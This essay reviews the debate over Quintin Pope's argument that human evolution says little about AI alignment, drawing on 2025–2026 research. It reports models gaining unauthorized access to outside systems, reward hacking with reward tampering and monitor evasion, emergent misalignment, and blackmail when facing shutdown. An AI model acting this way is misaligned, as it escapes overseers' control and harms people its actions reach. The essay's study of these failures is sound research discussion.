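Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies brain-like AI, doesn't count this as real continual learning. In the discussion under his post *You can’t imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), he imagines training a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then giving it textbooks on the subject. Nobody has run this experiment, but Byrnes predicts that the model would never understand linear algebra well enough to extend it, because its weights would stay fixed as it read. A student could study the same textbooks for weeks, and each chapter would change her brain and make the next one easier to understand. A commenter replied that a model can write explanations for itself and build on them, and that further scaling might make this work.

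Pope was right that nothing in principle stops a network from learning while in use. But "a difference of degree" can still be large, and this one has persisted through several generations of models.

Continual learning also affects Pope's argument about ice cream. He says modern humans aren't a case of deployment because they keep learning from reward in their new environment, but an AI that learns continually would do the same. It could acquire new goals from rewards in situations its makers never tested, much as people acquired a taste for ice cream. The better AI becomes at continual learning, the more the human example applies to it.

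### Why human abilities took off

Some predictions about how suddenly AI will improve also draw on evolution. In 2022, Nate Soares coined "sharp left turn" for a moment when an AI's abilities improve suddenly in many fields while its alignment fails to keep up. His central analogy was humanity, which went from stone tools to Moon landings in very little evolutionary time and stopped serving genetic fitness along the way.

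Pope attributes that jump to culture. Animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly all of that learning disappears when they die. Humans began to pass some of it on. If a brain makes two updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years, that is

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates

for every one update by natural selection. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learn survives them, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do. The estimate treats a brain update as worth at least as much as an evolutionary one, which Pope considers conservative.

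AI developers have no comparable store of discarded learning to recover. They put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the resulting weights, instead of running millions of tiny models and deleting them. They train each new model from scratch, but each uses far more computing power than the last. If every model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used only about 11% as much as the newest one, so recovering their learning would add little.

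Pope compares evolution to a car company run by "insane space clowns" who use landmines as hubcaps. Its cars explode, but the only lesson for other carmakers is not to use landmines. He still thinks AI progress could speed up sharply if AIs do AI research or gather their own training data, but he expects a smaller jump than the one humans got from culture.

This essay won Pope the Open Philanthropy prize. The prize prompted a reply from Kulveit, who points out that animals already pass on information outside their genes. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers inherit dams. In parts of a monkey's cortex, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey performs a hand action and when it sees another perform it. Kulveit finds it odd that only humans progressed so rapidly if passing on learning was so valuable and the means already existed.

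He suggests that culture may have been a second evolutionary process, running on brains, and that it discovered things like fire and symbolic language. He imagines a world in which an ancestor gains a 50% fitness advantage by repeating a particular 128-bit string. The ancestor's brain could have had room for the string all along, and progress would still jump when somebody stumbled on it. An AI might make a similar discovery even if little earlier learning had been wasted.

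Pope answered that the channels through which animals pass information to their offspring were already carrying as much as they could. They gave each generation a fixed head start, while human culture let the head start grow. Kulveit replied that this doesn't explain why culture began to accumulate when it did. That seems right, although Pope's account does explain how culture could speed up progress so much. The gap is a problem for Pope because he argued that evolution is irrelevant to forecasts *if* we understand what caused the human jump.

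In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Byrnes agrees with Pope that the genome resembles training code and that evolution is a poor analogy for training. But progress requires people to generate ideas, select the good ones and keep building on them, and he thinks Pope's account covers only the first. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, though nobody had given them new data.

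Pope had answered an early version of this in the comments under his April post. He wrote that a system can teach itself wherever it is better at judging its outputs than at producing them. Chess programs do this because the rules determine who won, and AI can do the same in formal mathematics, where a program can check every step of a proof. Byrnes counters that people also improve their judgement in fields with no such check, such as philosophy or running a business. He expects AI to acquire this general ability eventually, though probably not in a single training run.

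Byrnes also offers a replacement for the evolution analogy that is consistent with Pope's levels. In it, a minor god named Ev designs the human brain's learning algorithm and reward system 100,000 years ago, aiming for genetic fitness. She tests her design in Africa, goes away, and returns in 2025 to find people eating ice cream and taking drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them. Ev stands for AI programmers, and a human life stands for a training run. This argument is better than the original because it correctly attributes the failure to a designer's inability to foresee what her reward system will lead to once her creations can invent new options. Its weakness is that Ev was away for 100,000 years, while AI developers could watch more closely, as Byrnes acknowledges.

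### How much one case can prove

Mowshowitz objected to Pope's claim that evolution provides *no* evidence about how AIs will turn out. He imagined a history in which civilization advanced gradually over millions of years and people consciously pursued genetic fitness. He argued that anyone would find that history reassuring about AI, so our actual history must be at least slight evidence for worry.

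Pope replied in terms of probability. Let *G* be the hypothesis that some general feature of optimization causes sharp left turns, and *J* the human jump. Soares needs *J* to be very unlikely unless *G* is true. Pope thinks culture made *J* almost certain either way. Suppose that *G* starts with a probability of 20% and would guarantee *J*. Then

*P*(*G* | *J*) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × *P*(*J* | not *G*)).

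If the jump had a 1% chance without *G*, the probability of *G* rises from 20% to 96%. The probability of *G* rises to 33% if that chance was 50%, and stays at 20% if the jump was certain even without *G*.

So the "no evidence" claim is correct only if the jump was certain to happen even without *G*, and Kulveit's objections make it hard to be that confident. Mowshowitz is right that some evidence remains, but if Pope's account of culture is even half right, that evidence is far too weak to support a confident forecast of a sharp left turn.

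### The 2025 version

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the comparison in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". They argue that nobody could have predicted ice cream or the peacock's tail from natural selection, and that an AI's mature preferences will be just as hard to predict and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the book's online supplement, they repeat Yudkowsky's point about the information bottleneck. But they still describe both gradient descent and natural selection as processes that blindly adjust inner parameters until the outward behaviour is right.

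Barnett and colleagues answered in November 2025 with much the same distinction as Pope. They compare evolution to training an algorithm that then trains a network, so the final network's unexpected quirks are no surprise. Gradient descent, they argue, is closer to human learning, because both act directly on the connections that produce behaviour. They conclude that "you do get what you train for." For example, someone who grows up in a culture that universally condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

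The example works because the whole culture shares and demonstrates the same belief. AI training data, by contrast, contain many conflicting values, and raters sometimes reward answers that merely look good. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, another reply to the chapter, compares training to breeding, which falls between evolution and upbringing. Unlike natural selection, breeders choose animals for the traits they want, but they can select only for traits they can observe.

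Barnett and colleagues expect a wider bottleneck to bring an AI's values closer to its training, while Yudkowsky expects it to allow stranger values. A wider bottleneck lets through the developers' mistakes as well as their intentions, and we can't learn from human evolution which will matter more, because its bottleneck was so narrow.

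## Whether alignment keeps working as models grow more capable

Pope expects alignment to keep up with AI progress because he thinks existing alignment methods have usually kept working when researchers found new ways to make models more capable. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, he expects that if simulated evolution produced a better network design, developers could still train it with RLHF. He thinks they could also use a learned optimizer, a second network that decides how to change the first one's weights, to train a model on human ratings. The optimizer might need some retraining first, because ratings would give it different signals from the ones it had learned on, but Pope calls such problems "ordinary engineering challenges".

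Some methods that sound alarming have become alignment methods. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, combines reinforcement learning with a model that rewrites its own future training data. In 2023 Pope considered it arguably the best alignment technique for language models.

Engineers have more time to fix such problems if abilities grow smoothly. On Bankless, Yudkowsky pointed to Go as an example of fast progress, since programs went from competing with professionals to challenging the world champion in about a year. Pope thinks progress on a single task is a poor guide to progress in general competence, which rises more evenly because it covers so many tasks. A lab could probably train a network to superhuman level at sorting lists in about a second, for example. A program can also score its own games of Go, but nobody can generate and grade a million scientific discoveries that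 way.

In his April 2023 post on the sharp left turn, the predicted moment when abilities outrun alignment, Pope also argued that any given part of a model's training data is unlikely to interfere catastrophically with alignment. If such interference were likely, he reasoned, alignment methods wouldn't work on current models.

### A method that works 99% of the time

Yudkowsky wants alignment researchers to think like computer security experts, who assume somebody will find any flaw. Pope objects that training an AI to have good values usually involves no attacker. In security, a defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. But if a training method produces good values 99% of the time, gradient descent won't adapt to defeat it. Pope therefore considers such a method "very close to a full alignment solution".

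Pope accepts that users attack finished models with prompts designed to make them misbehave. But he doesn't think an AI must resist every such prompt to have good values, since enough pain or starvation could make any person act badly. He cares whether an AI tries to avoid inputs that would corrupt it, as people try to avoid torture.

To deal with the remaining 1%, Pope suggests training several models, having them check each other, and searching for inputs on which they disagree. Suppose developers train five models and follow the majority, and each model has a 1% chance of bad values. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least three of the five go wrong is

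10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001,

or about 1 in 100,000. If every failure has a cause that affects all five models, the vote fails 1 time in 100, which is no better than using one model. Even if only a tenth of each model's failures come from a shared cause, the vote fails about 1 time in 1,000.

Pope himself argues that similar designs trained on similar data produce similar models. If he is right, the models should also tend to have similar flaws, which a search for disagreements between them would miss. Developers could vary the training runs more, but they would then have less reason to think that each run has the same 99% success rate.

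Developers will also need the method to work on many generations of models. If it has a 99% chance of working on each generation and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 20 generations is 1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 18%. How dangerous a failure is depends on whether people notice it while the model is still too weak to do lasting damage.

### What success on weaker models can show

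Mowshowitz objected that Pope's argument from the success of alignment so far assumes what is in dispute. He granted that this success counts for something, because current methods could have failed on current models, which would have been bad news. But the pessimists claim that the methods will break down as capabilities advance, and success on current models does little to refute that.

The usual reply is iterative deployment, in which developers release a series of slightly better models and update their safety methods each time. A LessWrong writer who went through Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* point by point in April 2026 argued that developers only need to get alignment from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, not from GPT-3 to GPT-5.4, and can use their existing models to help with each step. The writer noted that no sharp jump in capabilities had arrived, although AI companies were already using AI heavily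 in their own research, and that AI agents accepted new instructions halfway through a task instead of resisting them. The writer came away less impressed by Yudkowsky, because his warnings often depended on vague terms such as "sufficiently powerful", and more impressed by Paul Christiano, whose more specific predictions had turned out well.

Several readers disagreed. One argued that danger might not grow smoothly even if capability does. Two models in a row could seem harmless and a third probably fine, and then a slightly more capable one could fool its tests until the company put it to work internally. Another reader argued that Anthropic's evidence against hidden misalignment relies substantially on its models being unable to hide it. That evidence gets weaker as the models become more capable, even if their values stay the same.

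Iterative deployment therefore depends both on small steps and on developers discovering each failure before it does serious harm. In 2026, they didn't always discover failures in time. Anthropic reported four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security exercises. The exercises were supposed to be cut off from the internet but had been misconfigured. Anthropic's audits before release had not detected misalignment this severe. In the most serious case, the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated despite considerable evidence that they were real. When Anthropic tested one of its newer monitors on the record of that incident, the monitor also accepted the model's reasoning.

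Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. In a later simulation, the model from the most serious incident took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. More alignment training also reduced the biased reasoning. This supports Pope's view that engineers can reduce such problems, but the critics were right to doubt that tests would reveal them first. The case also weakens the claim that training has no adversary, because a model can mislead the systems that check it without plotting against its makers.

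### What developers can see and change

In late 2023 Belrose and Pope published "AI is easy to control", an essay that put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They called AIs "white boxes" because developers can inspect every weight and use gradient descent to change behaviour directly. Parents and teachers have to shape a child's brain from outside, yet most people turn out reasonably kind. Developers can also reset an AI's memory and repeat an experiment exactly. If an AI were secretly planning to kill its makers, Belrose and Pope expected gradient descent to dismantle the circuits behind the plan and reuse them for something that improves performance.

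Byrnes agreed in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023) that developers can see and change all of a model's weights. But he said it might take decades to find a satisfying explanation for why a model answers "apple" instead of "banana", while aircraft designers could probably explain much sooner why their plane pitches to the left. Nate Soares, in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, likewise saw a huge gap between having the weights and understanding them.

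Byrnes also thinks evolution does more than parents to make adults kind. He thinks children have innate drives that lead them to care about others and fit in, and nobody knows exactly how those drives work. RLHF captures what adults prefer without copying the drives that produced those preferences. For example, a model could learn which jokes people find funny without having whatever makes babies laugh.

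Byrnes's larger objection was that the essay assumes future AI will resemble current language models. He expects more brain-like systems that keep changing their weights as they think. An experiment on such a system would be hard to repeat, since the system would be different afterwards. He also noted that a person can keep a secret desire for years without the brain erasing it. Belrose replied that the arguments don't depend on AI resembling a language model, as long as developers align it with a method that works directly on its internals.

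Even in a language model, gradient descent removes a secret plan only if the plan makes the model do worse in training, so it would do little to remove a plan that barely hurts the model's performance until the model is free to act. Access to the weights gives developers an advantage that parents raising a child don't have, but the advantage would be much greater if developers knew what to look for.

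Byrnes later suggested why the two camps interpret current models so differently. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he describes an "Approval Reward" in the human brain that plays a large part in morality and self-image. Today's language models behave as if they had something similar. Optimists expect powerful future AIs to have it too, while pessimists expect those AIs to pursue their goals without it.

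Byrnes would be pessimistic even if alignment had an easy technical solution, because some people wouldn't use it. Someone who wants to win a war or make a fortune may build an AI that pursues that goal without restraint. This could happen even if alignment methods kept working from one model to the next.

### Bad behaviour that spreads

Experiments on emergent misalignment test Pope's argument that a small part of the training data is unlikely to ruin a model's alignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the original study, in which Betley and colleagues further trained well-behaved models on code with security flaws. The models went on to write insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen models. It did not appear when the researchers used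 secure code, or when they presented the insecure code as teaching material.

This result counts against Pope's argument about data, but not decisively, because the models learned the insecure code last, rather than as a few pages mixed into a huge collection of text. It also supports Yudkowsky's warning that developers can train for one thing and get another, although he expected strange goals and these models behaved like recognizable villains.

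The teaching-material test makes the result look partly human, because similar code had different effects depending on the apparent reason for writing it, and people also judge an action by its purpose. But a programmer who takes money to hide a flaw doesn't usually become abusive about everything else. Characters in stories are more consistent, and a villain in one scene tends to be a villain in the next. A model that has learned from text may have picked up that pattern. If so, it uses human-like concepts but combines them into a character differently from the way people do.

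Researchers disagree about the cause. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), some think the extra training strengthens a bad persona the model already contained. Others think the model responds to the intent implied by the data, or that the spread results from the training process itself. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because it changes substantially when different judges score the same answers.

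*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activations before the narrow training could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. This fits Pope's view that what a model has already learned shapes how it generalizes. The team also varied the learning schedule, but found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned. This suggests that several training runs on the same bad data would all produce misaligned models, which would make a majority vote among them less useful as a safeguard.

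Instructions can have similarly broad effects. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* gives the example of xAI's chatbot Grok. The company told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and Grok went on to call itself "MechaHitler" and make antisemitic remarks.

### When training rewards cheating

Pope's remedy for the ice cream problem was "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". He conceded that this is harder when the reward function is learned. For example, if raters prefer confident answers, a reward function learned from their ratings may favour confident mistakes.

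Pope doubts that systems adopt their training objective as a goal, and this includes reward. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed rewarding AIs when people look and sound happy, and Yudkowsky argued that this would lead an AI to fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Pope doubted that Hibbard's plan would work but didn't think Yudkowsky had shown why it would fail. In line with shard theory, Pope thinks the result would depend on what the AI was thinking when it earned the reward.

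Anthropic researchers tested what happens when training does reward bad actions. They trained a large Claude model in 80 environments where they knew a model could cheat. It learned to cheat, and in simulated security exercises it attacked outside systems to get an answer key. The model had never made such attacks before this training. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and it tried to get around safety monitoring.

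The spread had limits. The model seemed well aligned where there was no clear grader to please, so ordinary alignment tests barely revealed the problem. The team also found no sign that the model was trying to preserve itself.

Pope was right about the cause, since rewarding cheating produced more cheating, in more serious forms. But the model's written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that training almost never makes a system want what the training measures. His main example was a text predictor, whereas this model had been through far more reinforcement learning. The result doesn't fit Yudkowsky's prediction of strange goals either, because wanting a high score is one of the least surprising goals such training could produce.

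The researchers said nobody has a general solution to this kind of cheating and that it will probably get harder to remove as models get smarter. Pope's advice is sound, but developers can follow it only if they recognize bad actions by a model that may be better at the task than they are.

### Good behaviour that spreads

Earlier Claude models sometimes chose blackmail in fictional tests where they faced being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced most of the problem to a gap in the models' alignment training, nearly all of which consisted of chat. That had been enough while people mainly used the models for chat, but not once the models could use tools and act as agents.

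This is close to a direct test of Pope's claim, and the existing training did not carry over by itself. The team then tried several ways of retraining Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it behaved badly in dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Further training | Bad behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of refusing in similar dilemmas | 15% |
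| Similar examples, with better ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| The same method with nearly three times as much text | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

Training on the advice examples worked as well as training on the largest set of dilemmas, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. This held even though the user faced the difficult choice in these examples and the AI only talked it through. The model also did better on a broader set of alignment tests. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the team skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for it, bad behaviour rose to 19%.

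In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about those principles and on stories about AIs that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, though few of the stories resembled the test.

These results favour Pope. A new capability exposed a failure, and engineers greatly reduced the failure with methods much like their existing ones. But Pope expected developers to instil a tendency mainly by supplying plenty of examples of it, and the table shows that thousands of examples of the right action did little until better reasons came with them. Training on dilemmas close to the test also raised the test score without a matching improvement elsewhere, so a developer who relied on that score would have been too confident.

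Agents continue to fail in new ways. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud. Anthropic has had AI agents try to fix ten alignment failures, and considers the results an early sign that AI could soon automate some of this work.

Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through further reinforcement learning, but this training was also meant to make the model harmless. They have no systematic evidence about how their methods work on larger models, and they don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat where training rewards it. In its work with AI agents, Anthropic did not test whether the repairs last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how developers now make models more capable.
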